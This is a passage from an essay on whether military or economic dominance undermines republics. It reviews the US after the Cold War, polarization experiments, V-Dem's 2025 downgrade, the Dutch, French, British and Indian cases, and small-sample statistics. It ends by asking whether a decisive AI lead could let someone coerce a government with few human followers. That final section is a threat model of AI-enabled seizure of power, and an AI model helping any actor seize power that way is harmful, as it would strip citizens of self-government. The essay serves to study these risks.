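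Friedberg's account supports Hamilton in an unexpected way. He thinks the United States could keep a weak central government for its first 150 years because it faced few serious military threats. By the time one came, its institutions and its distrust of government were established enough to resist pressure for a much stronger state. If so, the effects of safety can last well into a dangerous period, and a republic that becomes strong after generations of safety may resist that pressure better than one that has always lived under threat.

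### The rival and the civil rights movement

Competition with the Soviet Union also put pressure on the United States to treat its citizens better. After 1945, newspapers around the world reported on segregation, including insults to visiting nonwhite diplomats. Dudziak shows that the Soviet Union exploited these stories, and that the State Department considered them a serious problem in Asia, Africa and Latin America. In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case in which the Supreme Court later ruled against segregated schools. The brief argued that racial discrimination had to be seen in the context of the "world struggle between freedom and tyranny".

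It is harder to show that this changed the Court's decision. Dudziak presents the Cold War as one critical factor among others, including moral conviction and Black political pressure. According to SuperSummary's study guide to her later book, *Cold War Civil Rights*, she found no direct evidence that the justices discussed foreign relations in the case, though some had travelled widely and must have heard the criticism. Her evidence about the executive branch is much stronger, because its officials put their reasons in writing.

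*The Unsteady March*, by Klinkner and Rogers Smith, identifies only three periods of substantial progress toward racial equality in American history: after the Revolution, after the Civil War, and from 1941 to 1968. These periods were separated by 60 to 75 years of stagnation or retreat. Each period of progress involved a large war that required Black Americans' labour and service, an enemy whose nature led American leaders to talk about equality and democracy, and a protest movement that pressed those leaders to act on what they said. The need for such an enemy would explain why the First World War, in which Black soldiers also served, brought so little progress. Klinkner and Smith call their answer suggestive, which is fair, since they derived the pattern from the same three cases that support it.

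The Cold War gave the Justice Department a reason to support Black plaintiffs, but it also helped the opponents of civil rights. Briker and Driver show in *Brown and Red* that segregationists in the North and South attacked integration as a communist project and civil rights activists as communist agents. Many segregationists sincerely believed this, and the argument turned their regional cause into a national one. The FBI justified its wiretaps on King partly by citing an adviser's alleged communist connections.

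On balance the rivalry probably helped American democracy, because the United States was competing for the support of newly independent countries whose people were mostly not white, and segregation reduced its influence there. Sallust thought a feared enemy made citizens behave well by uniting them, but in the United States the enemy helped by giving a mistreated minority a way to embarrass the government. This worked because Moscow claimed to offer a fairer society and foreigners were deciding whether to believe it. Washington would have faced less pressure if its rival had made no such claim, or if nobody had had an alternative to the United States.

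## The United States since the Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and for about two decades no other state came close to matching American power. Russia kept the Soviet missiles, so Americans were never completely safe, but the rivalry that had shaped their politics for more than forty years was over. No modern republic has come closer to Rome's position after 146 BC. If Sallust was right that a feared enemy keeps citizens united, Americans should have become more divided. Desch also expected cohesion to fall when threats were low. Americans did become more divided, but it is much harder to show that losing the enemy was the cause.

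### When the division began

Political scientists distinguish ideological polarization, the distance between the parties' policies, from affective polarization, people's tendency to like their own party and dislike the other. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, an interview about her book, Myrick (2026) says that over the last three decades ideological polarization has risen substantially in the US Congress, as has affective polarization among the American public.

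The external threat hypothesis holds that the Soviet collapse caused American polarization. Scholars often trace it to Sumner, who wrote in his later book *Folkways* that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside". This is compatible with his view that safety favours liberty, since a people can be united and still lose its freedom. More recently, Joseph Bafumi and Joseph Parent made the testable prediction that American polarization would fade as China caught up with the United States.

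The timing of U.S. polarization fits the hypothesis poorly. Polarization in Congress was low in the early Cold War but began to rise in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union was still formidable. Carothers (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Democratic Backsliding on U.S. Power*, traces the split to the 1960s, when a progressive vision of the country and a conservative response to it emerged. Over the next two decades, each party aligned with one of them. He thinks the conflict became more toxic in the 1990s, which fits the hypothesis. But around the same time, Southern states were moving to the Republicans, incomes were growing more unequal, Congress was changing its rules in ways that rewarded party discipline, and partisan radio and television were spreading.

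Other countries also lost the Soviet Union as an enemy. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared affective polarization in twelve rich democracies over about four decades and found that it rose fastest in the United States and fell in several others, including Germany. West Germans had lived next to Soviet armies and so lost a closer enemy than Americans did, yet they came to dislike each other's parties less.

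### Myrick's three tests

In 2021 Rachel Myrick tested the hypothesis without relying on a comparison between the Cold War and the years after it. She considered two ways a threat might unite people. It might show politicians how serious a danger is, so that they set aside their differences and defer to the president. Or it might lead people to see themselves as Americans first and Democrats or Republicans second.

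Myrick collected speeches that members of Congress made between 1873 and 2017 about thirty countries that had at some point caused a security crisis for the United States, 71 crises in all. A computer program then predicted each speaker's party from the words alone. If it was right only half the time, the same as guessing, the two parties were talking about the country in the same way. The more accurate it was, the more they differed. Myrick used speeches because votes are too rare. Between 2000 and 2015, Congress held only 18 recorded votes on North Korea, but its members made 4,468 speeches about it.

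If threats unite politicians, the program should have made more mistakes during a crisis. In some versions of the analysis it did, but the difference was at most a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores normally vary. The result was statistically reliable only when Myrick left out changes that affected debate about every country at once. Looking only at violent crises, or only at those involving the Soviet Union, barely changed the result. A few crises before 1940 coincided with milder partisanship, and recent ones with slightly stronger partisanship.

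For the second test, Myrick used 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012, with 1.8 million respondents. For each poll, she calculated the gap between the president's average approval in his own party and in the other party. This gap narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations during a crisis. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, half of the effect had disappeared and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. Violent crises seemed to have longer effects. But polarization in Congress mattered far more. When it was one standard deviation higher, the approval gap was 0.75 standard deviations wider. The attacks of September 2001 united Americans for a time, but within two years the gap was wider than ever before.

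The third test was an experiment on 2,500 American adults in June 2019. A fifth of them read nothing. The others read a short report, based on real intelligence assessments, about China's military expansion, its spying and its ability to attack American power grids. Myrick told half of these readers that it came from nonpartisan experts and the other half that it came from the Trump administration.

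When the experts were the source, Democrats and Republicans differed about a third as much over how much of a threat China posed as they did among people who had read nothing. When the Trump administration was the source, they differed twice as much, and the gap over whether military force against China was acceptable also roughly doubled, growing by about nine percentage points. Neither version made people like the other party more. The difference between people's ratings of the two parties, on a scale from 0 to 100, shrank by one to three points, which could easily be chance. Adding a passage about China's threat to democracy and human rights did not help.

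### A second experiment on China

Yeung and Xu repeated the experiment in September 2023, when Joe Biden was president and politicians in both parties had become more hostile to China. Some of the 3,335 Democrats and Republicans in the study read a warning about China from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts, and the rest read nothing. All of them then gave their views on raising military spending, limiting scientific exchange, reducing trade with China, and supporting American companies in strategic industries.

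Every warning raised average support for every policy in both parties, including warnings from the other party's president. No gap between the parties widened by a statistically reliable amount, though the Trump warning came close on military spending. The Biden warning narrowed the gap on scientific exchange. Yeung and Xu therefore did not confirm Myrick's finding that a partisan messenger widens the gap between the parties. They suggest that by 2023 both sides already believed in the threat, and both parties in their sample were more worried about China than those in Myrick's sample had been four years earlier.

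Yeung and Xu did confirm Myrick's other main result. They measured affective polarization in four ways, such as trust in the other party and willingness to mix socially with its supporters, and found no measurable decrease in any of them. The one partial exception in the literature is a 2024 study by Schwartz and Tierney, which found that a vivid, emotional account of the Chinese threat could reduce hostility between the parties, but only if people also learned that leaders of both parties agreed about the threat.

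These experiments are poorly suited to testing a change that takes decades. The control group, which read nothing, had been hearing about China for years, so the few sentences given to the others could add only a little fear. The experiments also test the effect of adding an enemy, but the hypothesis is about losing one. If a rival restrains politicians by shaping whom parties nominate, or which bills they are willing to pass together, a survey that takes a few minutes will not detect that effect. Myrick's polls cover sixty years, but for most of that time the Soviet threat was already present and each crisis only added to it.

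So the tests are good evidence that a new enemy doesn't quickly reunite a divided country, but weaker evidence about whether the old enemy had slowed the division. The second possibility rests on a single case, the Cold War, from which, as Myrick points out, scholars also derived the hypothesis. Competition with China is gradually becoming another case. Americans in both parties grew more afraid of China between 2019 and 2023, yet in mid-2026 Carothers still called their polarization severe. The period is short, but it offers little support for Rehman's hope that this competition will discipline American politics.

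### Presidential power after September 2001

Division endangers self-government only if it helps rulers escape control. American presidents did gain power after al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. Three days later Congress authorised President George W. Bush to use force against anyone he judged to have planned or aided the attacks, or to have sheltered those responsible. Only one member voted against it. In October Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave the police and intelligence agencies wider powers to search and monitor people.

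Bush took other powers without asking Congress. He ordered wiretaps without the warrants that Congress had required since 1978, created military courts by decree, and held prisoners at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, where his lawyers claimed that American judges had no authority. These actions closely match Gibler's account of what happens when a homeland is under threat.

Some checks recovered within a few years. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that a citizen held as an enemy fighter could contest his detention, in 2006 that Bush's military courts were unlawful, and in 2008 that the Guantánamo prisoners could take their cases to ordinary federal judges. Secret powers lasted longer, as they had in the Cold War. Newspapers exposed the wiretapping in 2005, and Congress legalised much of it in 2008. Congress did not end the government's mass collection of Americans' telephone records until 2015, two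 years after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked proof of it. Presidents of both parties also kept using the 2001 authorisation for more than twenty years, including against the Islamic State, which did not yet exist under that name in 2001.

Supremacy is a better explanation than fear of attack for the wars that presidents fought against countries that could not threaten American territory. A state far stronger than its enemies can fight without conscription or a special tax, so legislators lose little by leaving the decision to the president. In 1999 President Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its treatment of Kosovo, although the House of Representatives had split 213 to 213 on whether to authorise the air war. In 2011 President Obama kept bombing Libya past the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution, and his lawyers argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities".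 In February 2026 President Trump went to war with Iran, and in April Myrick said that Trump had faced no real constraint from Congress or the public.

Partisanship further weakens the checks on presidents. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to imagine a crisis under either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They tended to approve of a response when their own party's president made it and to disapprove of the same response from the other party's president. A president whose supporters judge him this way has less to fear from a mistake, and members of Congress from his party have little reason to investigate it.

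Threat therefore explains most of what presidents gained in 2001, and supremacy explains the ease of later wars. Neither explains well why the president's power grew quickly at home in 2025, when nobody had attacked the country. A president with a loyal party in Congress could use powers that earlier governments had created for other purposes. Trump, for example, imposed many of his tariffs under a law meant for international emergencies. The Supreme Court ruled against this in February 2026, and Nord and colleagues report that he then imposed a new 10 percent tariff under a different law.

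### V-Dem's ratings and their critics

V-Dem's score for American liberal democracy fell by 24 percent in 2025, and the United States dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Nord and colleagues call this the largest one-year fall in American history, based on data going back to 1789. Congressional restraints on the president reached their lowest level in over a century. On a scale from 0 to 4, the score for whether Congress would question illegal or unethical conduct by the executive fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. Freedom of expression reached its lowest level since the end of the Second World War, which V-Dem attributes to lawsuits against newspapers, pressure on broadcasters and universities, and harassment of journalists.

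These numbers come from experts' judgements, and political scientists disagree about how far to trust them. In 2024 Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared such ratings with measures that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. They found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade, and suggested that experts who kept reading about democratic decline might have become stricter. V-Dem researchers replied that they found little evidence of such a bias. They also argued that objective measures miss the subtler methods of modern rulers, who often weaken courts and newspapers without cancelling elections.

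Some of the evidence on the United States does not depend on the experts' mood. Nord and colleagues count 225 executive orders signed by Trump in 2025 and 49 laws passed by Congress, almost all on minor matters. Trump also dismissed the inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside the government, at 17 or more agencies. These facts support the direction of V-Dem's score but not its exact size. A low number of laws, for instance, can also result from a narrow majority. V-Dem points out that other scholars and organisations reached similar conclusions, but many of them follow the same news and read each other's work, so they could share the same mistakes.

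V-Dem rated American elections as largely unaffected, but its 2025 figures still described the 2024 vote. After that vote, the Justice Department demanded voter records from nearly every state and sued the 24 that refused. The president also issued an executive order to require proof of citizenship from people registering to vote, though courts blocked many of its provisions. In March 2026 the V-Dem Institute said the November midterms would be "a critical test" of the country's elections and its democracy.

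### After the November 2026 elections

Trump's Republican Party lost the 2026 midterms heavily. Three days after the vote, Langfitt (2026), in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, reported that political scientists considered democracy one of the winners. Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, found that 81 percent of those who voted for Republican candidates, and nearly all of those who voted for Democrats, were confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately. These figures measure trust in the count rather than its accuracy, but trust matters in a country where thousands of people stormed the Capitol in 2021 to stop Congress from certifying an election result.

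The American system worked by the kind of measure Little and Meng use, which is whether a ruling party can lose. Brechenmacher (2026), in *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health*, agrees but thinks this measure is suitable only for judging elections. She credits local control of voting with limiting federal interference, and notes that many lower courts resisted unlawful orders and that attempts to prosecute the president's opponents mostly failed. But a midterm defeat doesn't repair the damage done when the administration removed the inspectors general and used the Justice Department for partisan ends, nor does it fix the conflict-of-interest rules that failed to stop the president's family from enriching itself.

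Brechenmacher also doubts that voters were defending democracy. About seven in ten told pollsters that Congress was not doing enough to check the president, but she thinks high fuel prices, a weak economy and the Iran war mattered more. If she is right, Trump resembles the incumbents in *Democracy in Trouble* who lost power through their own blunders, and a more competent leader might have won. The Iran war also shows that fighting can still hurt a dominant state's leaders politically. Congress did not stop it, but within a year the war had helped turn voters against the president's party.

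Research on recovery from democratic decline is mixed. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed about 70 percent of recent episodes, often around the first election after the decline began. Brechenmacher cites research finding that a change of government alone rarely repairs an established democracy. Both findings can be true because a recovery may start at an election and then stall. Poland voted out its ruling party in 2023, but two years later V-Dem still rated the country below its 2015 level.

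### Whether dominance was the cause

V-Dem counts 12 countries as moving toward autocracy in 2005 and 44 in 2025, and almost none of them are dominant over their rivals. Leaders in Hungary, Serbia and Turkey weakened courts, legislatures and newspapers, much as V-Dem describes in the United States.

The speed of the American decline is the best argument that something more was involved. According to Nord and colleagues, a fall of this size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about a decade under the leaders of India and Turkey. But they also point to a feature of American politics unrelated to power abroad. The United States is the only country where a nationalist movement of this kind took over one of the two parties in a rigid two-party system. Once that party won both the presidency and Congress, few members of Congress wanted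 to use their power to stop the president.

The dates also count against dominance as the main cause. The American score was still high after 25 years without a rival of equal power. It fell to 0.73 during Trump's first term and partly recovered before the much larger fall of 2025. American supremacy was greatest in the first half of this period and was already shrinking, as China grew, when democracy declined. Someone who believes, like Polybius, that dominance corrupts republics slowly could say that 25 years is a normal delay, but a theory that allows any delay is almost impossible to refute.

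Dominance may have contributed indirectly by leaving the country with a large security apparatus. In 2025 Trump sent National Guard troops into several American cities and Marines into Los Angeles. But the country built most of that apparatus to compete with the Soviet Union. If the apparatus is to blame, the causes are the rivalry and the failure to dismantle what was built for it, as Gibler's theory would predict.

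Cause and effect may also run the other way, with domestic decline reducing a country's power abroad. Carothers sees this happening to the United States in four ways. The country is less attractive to allies, investors and skilled immigrants. It is less reliable, because each new government may abandon the last one's agreements, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal. Its policy is less effective, because the president has cut the National Security Council's staff by about 80 percent and ignored Congress. Carothers thinks this helps explain why the administration attacked Iran without seriously studying whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Finally, he argues that the president has let his family's business interests in the Gulf distort policy there.

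Carothers relies on examples rather than measurements, and the effects of democratic decline are hard to separate from those of one president's choices. Trump's dislike of alliances would have worried allies even if Congress and the courts had kept all their powers. But if Carothers is even partly right, researchers cannot assume that changes in American power preceded changes in American democracy.

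Carothers argues that the United States loses power without democracy, which gives its leaders a reason to protect democracy only if they care more about the country's power than about their own. His last example suggests that some do not. He also warns against generalising from the American case, because the United States has depended unusually heavily on its reputation as a successful democracy since 1945. Rome, by contrast, did not rely on its subjects' admiration for its assemblies to make them obey.

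## Other dominant republics and what so few cases can show

Carothers's warning against generalising from the United States also applies to Rome and Athens, since each was unusual in its own way. This section adds five cases: the Dutch Republic, revolutionary France, Britain, India, and the United States itself after it beat Mexico in 1848. Each led in one region or one kind of power and usually had a rival somewhere that it could not have beaten, so none was decisively dominant in the strict sense. They are still useful because without them the argument would rest on three cases.

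### The Dutch Republic after 1648

Spain recognised Dutch independence in 1648, after eighty years of intermittent war. The Dutch were Europe's leading traders and had a powerful navy, but they were weaker on land, and England could challenge them at sea. Their republic was a union of seven provinces, each with an assembly in which city oligarchs usually had the most influence. Each province appointed a stadtholder, an official who commanded troops and helped choose magistrates, and most provinces picked the Prince of Orange.

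After the peace, Holland and Prince William II quarreled over the size of the army. Holland, which paid the largest share of the army's cost, wanted to cut it from 35,000 men to 26,000. William wanted to keep more men, but by 1650 the two sides were only a few hundred apart. UMass Dartmouth's *Prince William II’s attempted coup détat in Holland* (2016) reproduces an English spy's letters about what happened next. On 30 July William summoned six members of Holland's assembly separately and had each arrested on arrival. His guards had marched out that morning to a field with shooting targets, so that nobody would wonder why they were armed. His cousin led a force against Amsterdam, but rain and darkness delayed it, and the city shut its gates in time. Amsterdam still agreed to remove some of William's opponents from office.

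The spy complained that William now had "an Armie to keep himself Master at their Charge". The spy worked for the new English republic, which William hoped to overthrow, and so had reason to call him a tyrant. But the spy was right about who was paying for the soldiers.

William died of smallpox that November, and five provinces left the office of stadtholder empty until 1672. The city oligarchs gained the most. Guilds had sometimes used the stadtholder's help against the city councils, and some people who lost influence rioted. In 1672 France invaded with England and two German bishops as allies. Crowds pressed the assemblies to make William's son stadtholder, and a mob killed Johan de Witt, who had led the republic without a stadtholder.

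The crisis of 1650 could support Sallust's argument, since it came within two years of the republic losing an old enemy. But the two sides were fighting about the soldiers left over from the war, which better fits Gibler's worry about armies that outlast their enemies. The events of 1672 fit Hamilton's argument, because frightened people wanted a commander.

### The French Republic before 1799

France became a republic in September 1792, while already at war with Austria and Prussia. By the end of 1795 it had annexed Belgium and made peace with Prussia and Spain, and Austria made peace in 1797. This made France the strongest land power in Europe, but it had no good way to reach Britain, and its defeated enemies could rejoin the war.

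The Directory, a five-man executive, took office in 1795. When royalists did well in the elections of 1797, three of the directors brought troops into Paris, commanded by an officer General Bonaparte had sent, and cancelled the results in about half the country. The next year the government excluded more than a hundred newly elected deputies, mostly from the left. In November 1799 Bonaparte took power himself. A director who wanted a stronger government helped him, and soldiers cleared the lower chamber.

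Robespierre had seen the danger in December 1791, when he argued against going to war partly because army commanders decide their country's fate in troubled times. Montesquieu's mechanism also worked much as he described. Bonaparte's army lived off conquered Italy, and he sent money back to Paris, so the government depended on him more than he depended on it. Still, the coup came after a summer in which Austrian and Russian armies had driven the French out of most of Italy, and fear helped to discredit the directors. Victory had made Bonaparte popular enough to replace the government, but the likeliest cause of the coup is that a young government could not win elections and had got used to calling in soldiers.

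### Britain after 1815

After Waterloo no other navy could challenge Britain's for decades, though Britain could hardly have fought a great power on the Continent without allies. Hamilton's example of a safe island was then at its safest, but its government did not relax its control at once. In 1817 it suspended habeas corpus, the protection against imprisonment without trial, and in 1819 cavalry charged a reform meeting in Manchester and killed at least fifteen people.

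Britain reformed Parliament seventeen years after Waterloo. Before then, Dunwich, most of which had fallen into the sea, had 232 inhabitants, about 33 voters and two members of Parliament, while growing industrial cities had no members. In the crucial vote in March 1831, the House of Commons approved, by 302 votes to 301, a bill to change this. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck matched English members' votes with the riots, public meetings and petitions in the places that had elected them, and with what each member stood to gain or lose.

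Peaceful petitions and meetings influenced the vote more than fear of revolution did. Riots in towns had some influence, but riots in the countryside had none. Members from counties that would gain seats were more likely to vote yes. Fear may have mattered more in the general election a few weeks later, when local riots helped reformers win seats, according to an earlier study by Aidt and Franck. The prime minister, Charles Grey, had also said openly that he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow".

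According to The Victorian Web, the Reform Act of 1832 added 217,000 voters to the existing 435,000 in England and Wales. The encyclopedia article *Reform Acts* says that a second Act in 1867 added 938,000 to an electorate of just over a million, and that a third in 1884 raised the number from about 3 million to 5 million, a majority of adult men.

Supremacy probably did little to bring about Britain's extension of the vote. Britain had been fairly safe long before 1815, as Hamilton noted in 1787, but had not extended the vote then. Nor was it giving men the vote in return for military service, because it had no conscription until 1916. At most, supremacy probably made reform easier, since ministers did not have to worry that a foreign army would take advantage of unrest.

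### The United States after defeating Mexico

In February 1848 Mexico ceded a huge territory, including California, to the United States. Counting Texas, it had lost about half its land. Britain, which held Canada and had a far larger navy, was now the only neighbour that could threaten the United States.

The generals posed no threat to democracy. Zachary Taylor, a hero of the war, won the presidency in an ordinary election that November, and Winfield Scott, who had captured Mexico City, ran in 1852 and lost. The harm came from the dispute over whether to allow slavery in the land taken from Mexico. Three months into the war, Congressman David Wilmot had proposed banning it in any such land. The House passed his ban but the Senate did not, and members divided by region more than by party. A compromise in 1850 held for four years, until Congress reopened the question for land farther north.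 In 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency after promising to stop the spread of slavery. Seven states left the Union before he took office, and the civil war began in April 1861.

Slavery caused the war, and conquest made the issue of slavery much harder for politicians to avoid. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* lists conflict over who belongs to the political community as one of four threats to democracy, and a country that held about four million people in slavery had an extreme form of that conflict. Lincoln's secretary of state, William Seward, seems to have believed something like Sallust's theory. In April 1861 he suggested picking a quarrel with Spain or France, apparently hoping that a foreign war would reunite the states, but Lincoln did not act on the suggestion.

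During the Civil War, Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, at first without asking Congress. But the Union held its presidential election on schedule in 1864, even though he had expected that summer to lose it. Treisman reports that the Polity project counts the country as a democracy without a break from about 1800 until 2020, including the war years. That is generous for the 1860s, though the Union's voters never lost the power to remove their president.

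### India after 1971

In December 1971 India beat Pakistan in thirteen days, took more than 90,000 prisoners and secured Bangladesh's independence. Afterwards no other South Asian state could match India, but China, which had beaten it in 1962, still could.

In June 1975 a court found that India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, had broken election law in 1971, and it cancelled her seat in parliament. She was also facing mass protests and high inflation. Within two weeks she had the president declare an emergency. Her government jailed opponents without trial and censored the press, and parliament postponed the election due in 1976. She called an election for March 1977, apparently expecting to win, but lost badly and left office.

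The most likely cause is Gandhi's fear of losing power, an explanation that doesn't depend on India's dominance. But victory had made her extremely popular, and the war was also more directly connected, because the emergency the government declared when it began in December 1971 was still in force when she asked for another.

Nord and colleagues class India as an autocracy again at the end of 2025. By then Pakistan had been a nuclear power for decades, so India's lead over it was smaller than in 1971, and the return to autocracy is hard to attribute to India's victory that year.

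### The eight cases together

| State and start of its lead | How dominant | What happened to the checks | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 168 BC | No rival could beat it | Political massacre after 35 years, rule by an emperor after 141 | Armies and money from conquest that the Senate could not control |
| Athens, 478 BC | Supreme at sea | Short oligarchies after 67 and 74 years | Military defeat |
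| Dutch Republic, 1648 | Led in trade, strong at sea, weaker on land | Attempted coup after 2 years, stadtholder restored after 24 | A quarrel over the army, then invasion |
| France, 1795 | Strongest on land | A general took power after 4 years | A weak new government and popular generals |
| Britain, 1815 | Supreme at sea | Vote extended after 17, 52 and 69 years | Public pressure and political advantage |
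| United States, 1848 | Supreme over its neighbours, except British Canada | Civil war after 13 years, but the Union kept voting | Slavery in the conquered land |
| United States, 1945 | Strongest state, without an equal from 1991 | Presidents gained power, checks partly recovered, then fell sharply after 80 years | Cold War powers and party loyalty |
| India, 1971 | Supreme in South Asia | Emergency rule after 4 years, ended by an election | A leader's fear of losing office |

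Only Rome and France lost self-government for a generation or more while they were still dominant. The other losses are debatable. Athens in 404 BC and the Dutch in 1672 changed their governments just as they were losing their dominance, and the Dutch assemblies went on meeting. India's emergency lasted only 21 months. The United States lost its rating as a liberal democracy in 2025, according to Nord and colleagues, but its voters could still defeat the president's party in 2026.

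Statisticians have an exact method for judging how much a small count can show. Suppose every dominant republic has the same chance of losing self-government. If two of eight lost it, the lowest plausible chance, *L*, is the one at which two or more losses would turn up only 2.5 percent of the time. The highest, *U*, is the one at which two or fewer would be equally rare:

*1 − (1 − L)⁸ − 8L(1 − L)⁷ = 0.025*

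*(1 − U)⁸ + 8U(1 − U)⁷ + 28U²(1 − U)⁶ = 0.025*

Solving these gives about 3 percent and 65 percent. The same method produces the other ranges below. The last column covers the period until each state's lead ended or, for the American case of 1848, until the next American lead began in 1945.

| What counts as a loss | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Whole period of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
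| Lasting losses only | 1 of 8 (0.3–53%) | 1 of 8 (0.3–53%) | 2 of 8 (3–65%) |
| Short and disputed losses too | 2 of 8 (3–65%) | 3 of 8 (9–76%) | 6 of 8 (35–97%) |

Tracking the republics for longer raises the count of breakdowns, but over the whole period the definition of breakdown matters most. Most of the eight dominant republics survived under a strict definition, but most did not under a loose one. Counting the American Civil War as a breakdown adds one to every figure in the lower row.

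Even these ranges are too narrow, because the method assumes that the cases are independent and face the same risk. The United States appears twice, and Bonaparte's supporters drew on Roman history when they made him First Consul, so the cases are not fully independent. If only states with no equal rival count, the list shrinks to Rome and the United States after 1991, with one lasting loss in two cases. The exact range is then 1 to 99 percent.

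### How often other democracies break down

The eight states led for a combined 575 years or so, if Britain's lead ended in 1914. Two lasting losses in that time make a rate of about 0.35 percent a year, with a range from 0.04 to 1.3 percent. Treisman counts 22 democratic breakdowns worldwide from 2000 to 2018 in the Polity data. If there were about ninety democracies in a typical year, the rate was 1.3 percent a year. So dominant republics may have been safer than the average modern democracy, though their range also reaches 1.3 percent.

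Rich, long-established democracies are the harder comparison. For a country with America's wealth and history, Treisman estimated the yearly risk of breakdown at 0.04 percent using Polity, 0.07 percent using V-Dem, 0.6 percent using Freedom House and 0.00002 percent using a fourth index. The highest estimate is thirty thousand times the lowest, for the same country and type of model, so the result depends heavily on the choice of measure.

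Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a blog post, disputes an even bolder estimate, by the political scientist Adam Przeworski, of a 1 in 1.8 million chance that an American incumbent or opposition would refuse to accept an election result. The post notes that the data contain only 25 democracies older than fifty. Together they lasted 1,076 years past that age without a failure, but the exact statistical method still allows a risk of up to 0.34 percent a year.

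The years are not independent either, because a president serves for four of them and a recession hits many countries at once. Under a standard rule, an event that has not happened in *n* opportunities has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening at the next one. That chance is 0.1 percent if *n* is 1,076 years and 3.7 percent if *n* is 25 countries. Skeptonomics estimates a chance of 0.2 to 1 percent a year, before considering anything about a particular president.

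Over fifty years, a yearly risk of 0.04 percent adds up to about 2 percent, a yearly risk of 0.34 percent to 16 percent, and a yearly risk of 1.3 percent to 48 percent. One lasting loss of democracy among eight dominant republics is compatible with all three rates, so these cases cannot show whether dominance raises the risk, lowers it or has no effect.

The cases are a little more useful when considered one at a time. Nearly three quarters of the breakdowns in the Polity data happened in countries that had been democratic for less than twenty years and had incomes below $10,000 a head. France in 1799 fits that description, and India in 1975 was poor and had been democratic for only slightly more than twenty years, so dominance isn't needed to explain either breakdown. Treisman found no democracy that had failed after more than 52 years or at an income above about $26,000, leaving aside foreign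 occupation and Polity's 2020 downgrade of the United States, which he disputes. The Roman Republic was more than three centuries old when it defeated Macedon. It was not a modern democracy, and age may protect only those. But its fall, unlike Bonaparte's coup, does call for a special explanation.

The United States may now be another exception. Before 2021, the richest country to drop out of V-Dem's liberal democracy category was Poland, with an income of $25,000 a head, and the one that had been in it longest was Portugal, at 44 years. The United States dropped out in 2025 after more than fifty years in the category, and its income per head was $55,000 in 2018. Perhaps wealth and age protect democracies less than the models implied. But Portugal still holds free elections, so leaving the category can be much less serious than losing self-government.

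Researchers were arguing about that line before the American downgrade. Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, still rated the risk of an American breakdown as extremely low. Brownlee and Miao, in *A Quiet Consensus*, also think breakdown is unlikely in developed countries, though they concede to their critics that they had underestimated how much backsliding harms human rights. *The Value of Tyrannophobia*, one of the replies to them, argues that they do not separate breakdown from backsliding sharply enough, and that American democracy could erode a great deal without breaking down. Such erosion seems a more realistic worry for a dominant republic than breakdown does.

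### Which cases get counted

More cases would help, but there cannot be very many. Ferguson (2005), in *America, unconscious colossus*, cites an atlas that lists no more than seventy empires, and most of those were monarchies at home.

The choice of eight also favours famous stories. Writers on this subject all know Rome but rarely mention Venice, which beat its great rival Genoa in 1381 and remained a republic, though a narrow and aristocratic one, until Bonaparte conquered it in 1797. England is another candidate. In 1650 it was a republic whose army had almost finished conquering Ireland and was about to defeat the Scots. In April 1653 the army's commander, Oliver Cromwell, marched soldiers into Parliament and sent the members home. Adding Venice as a survivor and England as a lasting loss makes the count three of ten, with a range from 7 to 65 percent. The range hardly changes, but adding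 only one of the two would shift the result towards survival or loss, depending on which was chosen.

A subtler problem is that states do not become dominant at random. Britain could borrow more cheaply than France in the eighteenth century, partly because lenders trusted a Parliament that controlled taxation, and the money helped it win its wars. Parliament therefore strengthened British self-government and also helped make Britain dominant. Anyone comparing Britain after 1815 with an ordinary country would credit dominance with effects that came from Parliament. Republics too badly run to win their wars never appear in the table, so the cases that do appear probably make dominance look safer than it is.

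Long wars bias the table the other way. Rome and France got ahead by fighting for years, which would have given them large armies and famous generals even if they had not become dominant. The fair comparison is with republics that fought such wars and did not win, such as France in 1958. In May of that year, its army was bogged down in a colonial war in Algeria. Officers there helped to seize power in Algiers and prepared to land troops in Paris, and parliament handed the government to General de Gaulle to stop them. Polity counts this as a democratic breakdown, while Treisman leaves it out of his tally of causes because it fits none of his categories. France was not dominant at the time, but its army had spent years abroad and trusted its own officers more than the politicians at home.

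## Whether a decisive AI lead would act like earlier supremacy

The French officers of 1958 could threaten Paris only because enough soldiers were ready to follow them. In a country with a decisive lead in AI, someone might be able to threaten the government with hardly any followers. This is the main reason to doubt that Rome or Athens is a good guide to such a country. But it is far from certain that any country can win such a lead, or hold it long enough to matter.

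### Whether a lead would last

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay that quotes Bostrom's definition, described how one country might come to dominate the world without attacking anybody. Economies have doubled roughly every thirty years, and if they all grow at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, might end this pattern. A country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. In Davidson's simplest model, an economy that starts at size *Y₀* reaches this size after *t* years:

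*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

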